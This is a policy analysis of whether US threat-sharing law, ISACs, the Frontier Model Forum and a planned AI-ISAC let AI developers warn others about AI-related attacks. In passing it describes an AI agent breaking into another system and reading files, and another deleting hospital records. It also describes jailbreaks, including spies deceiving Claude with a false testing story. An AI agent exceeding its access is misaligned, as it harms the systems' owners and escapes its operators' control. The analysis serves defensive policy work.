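| An attacker's network addresses | Yes |
| A jailbreak prompt, worded to get a model past its safeguards | Yes if it was part of a cyberattack; otherwise arguable |
| The account of someone seeking help with a pathogen | No |
| A test showing that a model finds unknown software flaws | Yes for the flaws, probably not for the ability |
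| Evidence that its own agent entered another system | Yes for the technical facts |
| Evidence that someone stole a model's weights | Yes for the theft; arguable for what the thief could do |

Congress wrote the Act with network addresses in mind. They identify reconnaissance or remote control, and they can stay in a shared message even if they point to an individual, because they relate directly to the threat.

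Jailbreaks are harder to classify under the Act. The spies who used Claude in 2025 got its help by telling it a false story about security testing. That story was an attribute of an attack, so the Act allowed Anthropic to describe it to rival developers. The Act is less clear about a jailbreak that nobody has used yet, such as a prompt found by a developer's own testers that makes a model write malware. The prompt defeats a safeguard, but the Act covers methods of defeating a safeguard only if the safeguard is a "security control". On a narrow reading, a model's refusal to write malware is not a security control, because it protects other people's systems rather than the system it belongs to. A wider reading is also possible, because the definition refers to controls that protect "an information system" without saying whose. On the widest reading, any jailbreak is an attack on the integrity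 of the model itself, so even a prompt that unlocks advice about pathogens would qualify.

The pathogen account falls outside the Act because the Act concerns dangers to computers, while someone who asks a chatbot how to make a virus spread more easily may be a danger to people. Officials may use an indicator they already hold to respond to a specific threat of death or the use of a weapon of mass destruction, but that permission does not make a question about biology an indicator. The developer can still report a suspected crime where other law allows, but the report would include the customer's identity and would not have this Act's protections.

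A capability test can reveal specific flaws in software and show that a model is able to find them. Each flaw is a vulnerability, so under the Act Anthropic could share the flaws Claude Mythos Preview found in a company's software with that company or with CISA. The finding that the model can discover flaws involves no attack and identifies no particular vulnerability. The model itself may not count as a defensive measure, even though it detects flaws, because that definition covers "known or suspected" vulnerabilities and the model is valuable for finding ones that nobody suspected. Anthropic's briefing to CISA on what Mythos could do was therefore probably outside the Act, apart from any specific flaws or methods of attack it described.

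If a developer's own agent breaks into a system without being told to by the developer or an adversary, it is unclear whether anyone made an "unauthorised effort". The definition of a threat does not require malice or a human actor. The developer may not need to settle the question, because a vulnerability counts as an indicator whether or not anyone is threatening to exploit it. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a flaw, the method the model used to exploit it and the files the model read. All three would have met the definition of an indicator if the recipient had been an American hospital. Failed attempts can also qualify, because a threat need only be an action that *may* result in an effort to cause harm. The hospital might also want to know what instructions the agent had and which safeguards were missing, but these details are attributes of a threat only if the agent's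 conduct was a threat.

When someone steals a model's weights, the thief's methods and a description of the stolen files both count as cyber threat indicators under the Act, as they would for any other stolen data. An account of what the model can do arguably counts too, because the definition covers "potential harm caused by an incident". A report on a model's hacking ability is therefore easier to fit under the Act after someone steals the model than before.

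#### Users who only break the rules

The exclusion for consumer terms presumably exists to keep companies from sharing the details of ordinary customers who break their rules. Someone who gets a chatbot to write an obscene story, in breach of its usage policy, is not a cybersecurity threat. The exclusion does not cover a spy who breaches the same policy and also hacks into other people's networks. It also applies only to consumer terms, which section 650 does not define. Many companies use models under business contracts, and the exclusion does not cover breaches of those, although the conduct must still meet the rest of the definition of a cybersecurity threat.

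Distillation falls between these cases. A rival who wants to copy a model can open thousands of accounts, ask ordinary questions and train on the answers. If these are consumer accounts and the rival breaks only a ban on training with the outputs, the exclusion may apply. The developer could argue that copying on this scale harms the model's confidentiality, but each answer went to an account holder who was allowed to ask the question.

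#### Whether the definitions need changing

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says he thinks he could make a good case that the Act's existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He would still "absolutely" like Congress to update them, and gives distillation attacks as an example. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI, and that some observers consider wider definitions vital for companies to know what they may share.

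If information turns out not to be a cyber threat indicator, the developer will have shared it without the Act's protections. A cautious lawyer will therefore approve sharing the network addresses quickly but may hold back the jailbreak, even if a reading of "indicator" wide enough to cover it would probably win.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, heard similar concerns from experts in government, industry and academia for its technology assessment *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published on 20 November. Several of the experts named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key challenges. One of the assessment's 16 options for policymakers is to improve the sharing of cyber threat information. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), citing the body of the assessment, reports that experts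 see uncertainty over liability as a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools voluntarily. It adds that they told GAO the Act's age makes AI-specific threats difficult to report, and that they want a long-term renewal.

This is useful support, but it is expert opinion, not a count of warnings that were never sent. GAO was also mainly studying how attackers and defenders use AI, and it lists the complaint about data sharing among the obstacles defenders face with their own AI tools, so the complaint is weaker evidence about developers who need to disclose an incident.

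### Automated Indicator Sharing

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is the government's machine-to-machine exchange for indicators. It started in 2016, and CISA runs it. A participant signs the terms of use and connects a server to its security tools, which then send and receive indicators automatically. The service is free and voluntary, and handles only unclassified material. Most of the indicators come from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service.

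The DHS inspector general has reviewed the system five times. The latest review, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), gives these figures, in which the volume includes defensive measures as well as indicators:

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | not given |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1,732,389 |
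| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10,281,582 |

Participation fell by 65 per cent between 2020 and 2024. The number of items shared recovered in 2024, but almost entirely because of one cybersecurity platform, which joined in March and supplied 89 per cent of the public collection and 83 per cent of the federal one. Those shares imply that all other participants together contributed roughly 1.5 million items, not far above the total for 2023. The collapse in 2022 was also due to a single participant, a federal partner that had been sharing about nine million items and stopped.

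DHS OIG blamed inadequate outreach by CISA for the failure to broaden membership. The participants it interviewed called the system useful, but only ten of the 135 it contacted responded, and none were federal. CISA put the running cost at about $1 million a month and promised to decide by 30 June 2026 whether to keep the system if the Act expired. The inspectors general's joint report of December 2025 found that sharing had improved, with no known harm to Americans' privacy. Both reviews cover 2023 and 2024, so neither shows what happened during the lapses.

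For AI incidents, the system works best with material that was already the easiest to share. The programme defines an indicator as a technical artefact or observation suggesting that an attack is imminent or under way, or that a compromise may already have happened. A list of addresses from a developer's logs fits this definition well, but a laboratory test result or a three-page explanation of how an agent got past its restrictions does not. A developer can email such an explanation to CISA, but someone there then has to read it and decide who needs to know.

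### Lapses and stopgaps

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. Its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times, which takes the dates from CISA's guidance. Congress extended the Act after each lapse, first to the end of January 2026 and then to the end of September 2026. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a later funding package moved the expiry to 11 December.

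Under section 1510 of the U.S. Code, the Act will still apply after it expires to authorised actions taken before then, and to information obtained through them. A developer that shares an indicator on 10 December therefore keeps its protection, but one that waits until 12 December may have none. This gives developers a reason to send warnings early, though probably few incident teams are aware of it.

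Renewal has support from both parties and in both chambers. In 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously for a bill from its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, to extend the Act through 2035 with some changes. The full House has not voted on that bill, but on 22 July 2026 it passed a version of the annual defence bill that also extends the Act through 2035. The Senate's own defence bill failed a procedural vote on 14 July. In the Senate, Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Homeland Security Committee, has sponsored two bipartisan bills with ten-year extensions. One would change only the Act's expiry date, while the other, introduced during the first lapse, would also have retroactively protected sharing during that lapse.

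The committee's chairman, Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, has blocked a long-term extension. He told Roll Call that he would support one if Congress adopted his amendment barring federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, for example by sending the FBI to Twitter's headquarters. Paul objects to how the agency CISA tried, during the Biden administration, to influence platforms' moderation of posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Peters accuses Paul of confusing the agency with the Act, which has the same abbreviation.

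The Act has little to do with Paul's serious concern about official pressure on speech. Its definition of a threat already excludes anything the First Amendment protects, and it gives agencies no power to demand information from companies, though it leaves their powers under other laws unchanged. The Act is useful to Paul mainly because so many others want it renewed. Some defend expiry dates in general, arguing that Congress should regularly review national security powers. CNAS calls that a fair concern but argues that hearings and amendments can serve that purpose without letting the protections expire.

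Industry groups and the White House support renewal. In early November, 35 industry groups, including some representing banks and utilities, asked negotiators on the defence bill to keep the House's extension, DiMolfetta reported. The groups argued that defenders can share information only as fast as legal certainty allows, and that AI has made renewal urgent (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Renewal would protect their own members from lawsuits, so their urgency is partly self-interest. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has also argued for a long-term renewal, and told Nextgov/FCW that he wants exchanges that are "actionable", fast and two-way.

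Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*), so Paul will lose the chair when the new Congress meets in January. Peters is retiring, and Maggie Hassan, the next most senior Democrat on the committee, co-sponsored the bill that changes only the date. The prospects for 2027 therefore look better than those for December.

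*White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) reports that Congress had still not renewed the Act on 7 December, when the White House told regulators to find ways to encourage companies to share threat information voluntarily. Regulators can drop demands that discourage companies from sharing information, but only a statute can require a court to dismiss a lawsuit.

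### Does a lapse cut sharing?

Supporters of renewing the Act often imply that sharing would stop if it lapsed. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of the security company HackerOne, wrote that renewing it unchanged before it lapsed was "the only way to ensure continuity in public-private threat sharing". The argument has four premises: that a lapse removes companies' legal protection, that companies share because of this protection, that they share less without it, and that defenders suffer as a result. The Act's six-week lapse in late 2025 provides only weak evidence for testing this argument.

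When the Act lapses, its legal protections stop applying to new sharing, but sharing does not become illegal and other legal defences remain. The government can also keep running AIS, which DHS was already building under other powers before the Act passed. CISA told the inspector general that it had no near-term plans to switch the system off. During the first lapse, CISA kept some of its functions going despite a government shutdown and severe staff cuts, according to American Banker's *US cybersecurity progress is 'slipping,' report warns*.

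Legal protection helps, but it is not enough. The number of non-federal participants in AIS fell from 252 to 87 between 2020 and 2024, even though all of the Act's protections were in force. *Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2025) nevertheless found that policies and actions under the Act had contributed positively to sharing between federal bodies and others. The two findings are compatible, because companies may want legal protection before they share information but still need a reason to share it.

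There is little evidence that companies shared less in late 2025. Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. This deserves some weight because it weakens his own case for renewing the Act. But his members had joined an organisation that exists to share information, so they are among the companies least likely to stop. He also thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. That effect would be more worrying for AI incidents, because AI developers are newer to these arrangements than banks are, and it would not appear in counts of existing exchanges.

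The opposing evidence consists mostly of predictions. Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, told American Banker that the lapse was "likely to cause other industries to pull back" and leave blind spots. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) warned that the market for selling cybersecurity services to other companies might collapse without the Act's authorisations. The May 2026 version repeats that sentence, although the Act had by then lapsed twice without such a collapse.

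The lapse lasted only six weeks, though, and many companies probably expected Congress to restore the protections. A general counsel who would let an established sharing arrangement continue through a brief lapse might well end it if the Act expired permanently. The shutdown and the staff cuts also make it hard to tell what caused any drop in sharing during those weeks. Even if CISA published monthly AIS volumes, they would not show whether the lapse reduced sharing, because a single participant joining or leaving can change the total about tenfold.

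It is even harder to tell whether defenders suffered, because nobody outside a company can see a warning it decided not to send. Daniel did notice fewer alerts from CISA and less work by NIST to add context to newly published vulnerabilities, and he attributed both to lower "staffing and dollars". If he is right, the clearest loss of information in the year after the Act first expired came from the government, and renewing the Act would not have prevented it.

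## Sharing bodies: ISACs, the Frontier Model Forum and the planned AI-ISAC

The 2015 Act protects a company that shares a cyber threat indicator, but the company still has to know whom to send it to. A frontier developer that finds signs of an attack on a water utility probably has no contact there, and the utility may have nobody who can interpret what the developer sends. Membership bodies exist to solve this problem. American banks and utilities have had them for more than two decades and the largest AI developers have had one since 2023, but the two groups still have no standing link.

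### How an ISAC works

ISACs go back to Presidential Decision Directive 63, which Bill Clinton signed in May 1998. It directed officials to encourage the owners of critical infrastructure to set up a private centre that would gather reports of threats, analyse them, remove sensitive details and pass them on to industry and government. The plan was for a single centre, but each industry built its own, starting with the banks in 1999.

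Suppose an engineer at a water utility notices that somebody logged in to a pump controller overnight from an unfamiliar network address. An alert would typically travel like this:

1. The utility sends its ISAC the address, the time, the make of controller and a short account of what happened. It adds a Traffic Light Protocol label and states whether the ISAC may name it.
2. Analysts at the ISAC take out the utility's name and anything else that would give it away, such as the names of its machines.
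3. They check the address. If it belongs to a cloud service that thousands of businesses use, members that block it will cut off legitimate traffic. They also look for earlier reports that match.
4. The ISAC sends its members an alert with advice on what to look for.
5. Other utilities search their own records. If one finds the same address and tells the ISAC, the analysts know that they may be dealing with a campaign.

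WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) shows what members of the water sector's ISAC receive, although it covers a policy change rather than an attack. It has a TLP:CLEAR label, a two-paragraph summary, an analyst's note on what the news means for utilities, and links to further reading. A utility worker responsible for both the pumps and the computers could read it in two minutes.

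Removing names and checking addresses takes staff and time, and an alert delayed by a day could lose much of its value. Automated Indicator Sharing is faster, but it delivers machine-readable addresses with little explanation.

ISACs can also share alerts outside their own sectors. They exchange information with each other through a National Council of ISACs and have established channels to and from the government, according to IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's centre, also runs forums on AI-related threats.

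### What ISACs achieve

Good measurements of what ISACs prevent are scarce. A utility that blocks an address after an alert, for example, seldom learns whether an attack would have come from it. IT-ISAC points out that people once considered the centres ineffective, whereas officials now propose a new one whenever they see a gap. This is evidence that the model is popular, but it does not show how well the centres work, and IT-ISAC has an interest in the model.

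A member of a sharing body receives every alert whether or not it contributes any, while contributing takes staff time and carries some risk that the details will reach a regulator or a customer. Each member therefore does best by reading the others' alerts and sharing none of its own. Automated Indicator Sharing has the same incentive problem, and it got most of its material from a single participant in 2024. Free riding could explain this, but so could the fact that a large security company sees far more attacks than a small one.

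Sectors also differ in their resources. A CISA advisory council warned in 2022 of "variation in the collective capability of each sector", according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Communications, energy and financial companies have since formed their own coalition to plan for crises, as HSToday's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (ACI) Launches to Strengthen National Resilience* reports. Water and health care were not among the founding sectors.

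Small operators are the hardest to reach. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, and many have no security staff to read an alert. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that such targets may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort in the past but probably will be as AI automates more of the work. If so, small operators will need ISACs more, although they are the operators ISACs serve least well.

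The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments, could offer free membership because CISA paid for much of its work. CISA's funding agreement with MS-ISAC's parent, the non-profit Center for Internet Security, ended on 30 September 2025, the day the 2015 Act first expired, and MS-ISAC then moved to paid membership. Many local governments report having fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). A county with so few has more use for outside analysts than a big city does, but will probably find the fee harder to justify.

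The pilot reported by SC Media lets state and local bodies use OpenAI's technology to find vulnerabilities and decide which to fix first. The tools may well help, because public-sector security teams often have limited staff and resources (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot*). The pilot also puts a frontier developer in regular contact with an ISAC. But SC Media describes a supply of tools and mentions no arrangement for OpenAI to warn members about attacks it sees in its own logs.

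### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Developers have their own sharing arrangement. On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement to exchange information about risks particular to frontier AI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
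- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. Examples include who the attackers may be, how they get in, and cyber threat indicators.
- **Capabilities of concern**, which could cause large-scale harm to society. Examples are abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and model autonomy.

The list covers several things that fit poorly under the 2015 Act. Members can exchange a jailbreak that nobody has used yet, or a test showing that a model is good at finding software flaws, without first deciding whether either is an indicator. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it. It can require them to keep one another's secrets, but it cannot get an outsider's lawsuit dismissed, which the 2015 Act can do. Antitrust law also limits what rivals may tell each other, even if they have an agreement.

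The second category covers only threats to models, not threats to people attacked with a model. The spies who used Claude in 2025 would still qualify because they manipulated it with a false story, but a criminal whose requests all look like ordinary programming questions might not. No category clearly covers a developer's own agent breaking into somebody's server, although the developer could describe it as evidence of a worrying capability.

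The Forum's announcement limits the exchange to members and gives its purpose, which is to manage "key risks to national security and public safety", but does not specify what a company may do with a rival's information. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports two uses. Members have improved the security of their own models, and the Forum has used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which can serve harmless or harmful ends.

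The Forum reports that members successfully shared information in the agreed categories during the first year, including collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. It does not say how many items they shared or how quickly, and it gives no example of an attack that sharing stopped. Confidentiality may explain some of these omissions, but a count would reveal very little, and without one outsiders cannot tell whether members share information often or only occasionally.

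Defenders are not part of the Forum's exchange. When the Forum launched in July 2023, its mandate was to set up sharing mechanisms among companies, governments and other stakeholders. In February 2026, it planned to bring in non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and to build further channels to government and others "as needed". Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page repeats the original mandate but describes only an agreement between member firms. Many developers have voluntary channels to CAISI. Individual members can still warn anyone about what they find in their own logs, so whether a hospital or a waterworks hears anything depends on the company that holds the information.

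### The partnership council and ANCHOR-CI

ISACs handle the day-to-day exchange of threat information. Until 2025, industry and the federal government discussed policy and planning largely under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a legal framework for councils from each sector. DHS established CIPAC on 24 March 2006, according to the Federal Register's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024).

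CIPAC needed an exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires public meetings, advance notice and public access to papers when an agency uses a group of outsiders for collective advice. Few power companies would describe their weak points under those conditions. A separate law, 6 U.S.C. § 451, lets the homeland security secretary exempt a committee, and successive secretaries exempted CIPAC.

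The exemption was limited. According to CISA (2024), only meetings seeking consensus advice had to take place under CIPAC, so a company could brief officials without it. The Freedom of Information Act still applied to CIPAC's records, although officials could withhold trade secrets and some other material. State and local participants also had to consider their own states' open-records laws, some of which did not explicitly protect infrastructure information.

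In September 2024 DHS renewed the council's charter for two years. Six months later, Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, abolished it. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) cites an executive order on reducing the federal bureaucracy. The official explanation was that the council had "fulfilled its purpose" (Friedman, 2025, *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners*). The same notice ended the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, whose members included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and executives from infrastructure companies.

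CISA told CIPAC's members on 14 March 2025 that it planned to "get the same authorities through some other name", according to JD Supra's *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership*. Doing so took more than 15 months. In the meantime, the oil and natural gas sector stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government, FDD reports. Representatives of several other industries said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with officials, according to Smart Cities Dive.

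These examples show companies withholding information for legal reasons more clearly than any from the lapses of the 2015 Act. They come from industries that wanted CIPAC back and had reason to stress the damage, but the oil and gas example is specific. CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, an opinion piece by a former CISA official, names three channels that remained open, run by CISA, the Energy Department and the NSA. It argues that none of them replaced the sector councils as a steady forum.

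#### What the replacement kept

On 1 July 2026, DHS published the notice creating CIPAC's replacement, ANCHOR-CI, which is short for Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure. The new body has an initial term of two years and can include councils for single sectors, problems that cross sectors, industries that span several sectors, and regions. In the notice, the secretary "hereby exempts ANCHOR-CI" from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, as quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*.

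Published accounts disagree about which of CIPAC's legal protections, if any, the new body, ANCHOR-CI, lacks. Smart Cities Dive reported that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections, and WaterISAC told its members the same. HIPAA Journal describes the lost protection as protection from antitrust and regulatory exposure. FDD reports that ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections.

The official documents support FDD's view. Neither the 2024 renewal notice nor CISA's explanation of CIPAC mentions any protection from lawsuits, regulators or antitrust law. Both describe an exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which ANCHOR-CI also has. Under section 451, the secretary can close a meeting but cannot make a court dismiss a lawsuit.

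Yet people who used CIPAC clearly believed that it protected them. A former DHS official told CyberScoop, in its January 2026 article *Sources*, that chief executives had counted on a liability shield for "one-to-many" conversations, whereas the 2015 Act covered only those between one company and the government. The official described the Act too narrowly, because it also lets companies share indicators with any number of other companies. But it protects companies from lawsuits over sharing with the government only if they use the DHS process, and speaking in a meeting is not one of the listed routes. CIPAC's shield may have been mostly practical, because what an executive said behind closed doors was less likely to reach a plaintiff or a regulator.

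If that is right, ANCHOR-CI offers much the same protection as before. Companies may still share less, because the water sector's ISAC has told them that the protection is gone. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC, has called on the government to address the legal exposure. It would take DHS little effort to state clearly what participants are and are not protected from.

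Industry used to choose its own representatives on the councils, but CISA's director now approves members and can appoint others. FDD thinks this could help CISA convene people quickly in a crisis. In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, a former CISA official who runs a cross-sector industry group warns that federal oversight could make the councils slower and less candid. She also notes that the founding notice omits many of the rules on ethics, meetings and record-keeping in CIPAC's charter.

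For AI incidents, the new kinds of council may be more useful than the old ones. AI is not one of the 16 official critical infrastructure sectors, although a report in August 2026 proposed making it one, with CISA as lead agency (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Developers therefore had no obvious seat under CIPAC. A cross-sector council could let them meet privately with utilities and hospitals. It would be a good place to agree in advance on who calls whom during an incident, but a poor way to send urgent warnings.

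### The AI-ISAC

CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, tells AI providers, developers and adopters how to voluntarily share information about AI incidents with the agency and its partners, according to CISA's *Artificial Intelligence* page. It grew out of exercises in which companies and agencies rehearsed an AI security incident, and it includes checklists of what to send. The Playbook is guidance, so it cannot widen the 2015 Act's definitions or require anyone to use it.

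The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 called on DHS to establish an AI-ISAC, working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The centre would help every critical infrastructure sector learn about threats to AI security. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said that agencies were circulating a draft memo and that he knew of no timeline. He told reporters that officials were considering "a couple of different options" and looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. By November 2026, 16 months after the plan, the government had not announced a launch.

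The AI-ISAC's legal status will affect how a developer can share indicators with it and keep the 2015 Act's protection from lawsuits. If it is a private body, like most ISACs, the developer can use any means. If it is a government office, the developer will need to use the DHS process. If it is a hybrid, lawyers would have to work out which rule applies, so the memo needs to settle the question before the first emergency.

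In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which has taken on some of the same work. Its role is to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI firms and civil society (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). On 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes (*AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) found that CISA, which knows infrastructure operators best, was missing from public discussions of the task force.

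#### The argument over a new body

IT-ISAC thinks an AI-ISAC is unnecessary. It argues that other attack methods, such as phishing and customised malware, don't have their own ISACs. It also says that a sector's own centre knows how a threat will affect its members, whatever tool the attacker used, and that the government can already share intelligence on AI threats with existing ISACs. Meserole likewise told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions. Both IT-ISAC and Meserole's organisation have a stake in the decision, since a new body could compete with them for members and attention.

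IT-ISAC's argument works well for attacks that look the same to the victim whether a person or a model wrote the code. It works less well for facts that only a developer has, such as the prompt that got past a model's safeguards. A victim can forward a phishing email to an ISAC, but the prompt stays in the developer's logs. An AI-ISAC could give developers one place to report such facts, with staff who understand both models and infrastructure. Andersen also worried that the industry would build "a separate, parallel group" if the government designed the AI-ISAC badly, although the Forum's agreement was already in force when he said this.

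### A jailbreak aimed at water utilities

Suppose a developer finds that several users have a prompt that makes its model write working attack code for a common make of pump controller. The logs show the users' network addresses, a flaw in the controller and a list of 40 utilities they asked the model to scan. Different people need different parts of this information.

| What the developer knows | Who needs it most | Route that exists now |
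|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Other developers | The Forum, for its six members |
| The attackers' addresses | All water utilities | WaterISAC or CISA |
| The flaw in the controller | Its manufacturer, then utilities | The manufacturer directly, or CISA |
| The 40 targets | Those utilities | Direct contact, WaterISAC or CISA |

In principle, existing bodies can handle all of it. The controller's manufacturer is the simplest case, because there is only one company to find. *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), given to Congress, describes how Google discovered that criminals had used AI to help build an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Google contacted the software's maker directly, and the maker fixed the flaw before the criminals could use the exploit on a large scale.

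The prompt could reach the Forum's other five members quickly. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is not a member, and neither are the Chinese companies that release many of the strongest open models. If the prompt also works on their models, the attackers can switch to those. An AI-ISAC with wider membership could reach more developers, but this would not help with a model the attackers have already downloaded, because its developer can no longer change the attackers' copy.

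The present arrangements are most likely to fail for the utilities. The developer may never have dealt with WaterISAC, and the Forum's agreement does not give it a way to reach WaterISAC. The developer's staff would have to know that the water sector has its own centre, find the right person and persuade them that the message was genuine. This can cause delays, as when OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat in a public inbox for a day and a half. WaterISAC's analysts would then have to judge a report about model behaviour, which is not their usual work.

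An AI-ISAC could help at this point by separating the report into parts, sending the prompt only to developers, and giving WaterISAC the addresses and a plain description of the flaw. It should leave alerting utilities to WaterISAC, which already has the members, the format and the knowledge of pumps. If both sent alerts, an engineer would have to reconcile two messages during an attack.

But an existing body, either the Forum or CISA, could do this job with a few analysts on call, a list of verified contacts at each ISAC, and a written agreement on what each side may pass on. That would probably be quicker to set up than an AI-ISAC, which has been in planning for more than a year. The Forum's record weakens the case for relying on existing bodies, though. It has had a mandate since 2023 to connect companies with governments and others, but has so far built a channel only between its members.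 CISA is the better candidate if it has the staff, since it already deals with every sector and can receive indicators under the 2015 Act.

Neither design gets the warning to a town that doesn't belong to an ISAC. If the developer marks its report TLP:AMBER, WaterISAC can share it only with members who need to know. If the developer marks it TLP:CLEAR, WaterISAC can publish the warning for every utility, but the attackers can read it too. The developer could send two versions. One would give the attackers' addresses under TLP:AMBER, and the other would be a public notice naming the controller and telling operators to disconnect it from the internet. The attackers would learn that they had been noticed, but a town with no security staff could still follow the instruction.

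## Legal risks of telling others

A developer that warns a hospital about an attack can face legal claims over the warning, for instance from a customer who says the developer disclosed a private conversation. It can also face claims over the incident if its model helped the attacker or its own agent did the damage. The 2015 Act can protect the developer from claims over the warning, but no sharing law removes liability for the incident.

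Suppose a developer's AI agent deletes a hospital's appointment records and the developer emails the hospital the technical details. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the hospital cannot sue over the email if its contents are cyber threat indicators. It can still sue over the lost appointments, and it can learn from the email whose agent deleted the records. The Act does not stop the hospital's lawyers from using the email as evidence. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 does keep the incident reports it requires out of court, so voluntary warnings get less protection in this respect than mandatory reports.

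### Findings that become evidence

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other unless a legal protection applies. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers documents a party prepares because it expects litigation. After a breach, companies often have their lawyers hire forensic investigators, hoping one of these protections will cover the investigators' report.

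After an intruder took data on about 100 million Americans from Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm brought in Mandiant, a security company the bank already had on retainer. Customers suing the bank asked for Mandiant's report, and Capital One argued that it was protected work product, meaning material prepared for litigation. In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order in June. The magistrate found that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway, and that it had given copies to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm.

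A 2021 ruling against Clark Hill, a law firm, bears more directly on information sharing. A client sued the firm after hackers stole the client's files. Clark Hill had shared its consultant's report on the breach with its IT staff and the FBI, among others. The judge took this sharing as evidence that the report had not been written mainly for litigation, and ordered the firm to give it to the client.

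The 2015 Act's rule against waiver of privilege would probably not have protected either report, since it only preserves an existing privilege, and neither court found that the report before it was privileged. The rule also doesn't apply to copies sent to a hospital or an ISAC.

The usual way to share technical facts without risking legal privilege is to write two documents: a short list of the facts for defenders and a legal analysis that stays with counsel. This works if someone writes the list first. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) found from interviews with lawyers, investigators and insurers that counsel often tell investigators to leave out recommendations or not to write a final report. When counsel do this, there may be little to share.

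### Public records, regulators and investors

Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. Cyber threat indicators shared under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 are exempt, but a developer's briefing on what its model can do may not count as an indicator. If it doesn't, the developer would have to rely on the exemption for confidential business information. In Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), the Supreme Court held that this exemption applies at least where a company keeps the information private and the government has assured it of privacy. A developer can therefore strengthen its claim to the exemption by getting that assurance in writing before the briefing.

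The assurance would not bind a legislature or a foreign government. A senator's request was enough to make OpenAI's email to Services Australia public.

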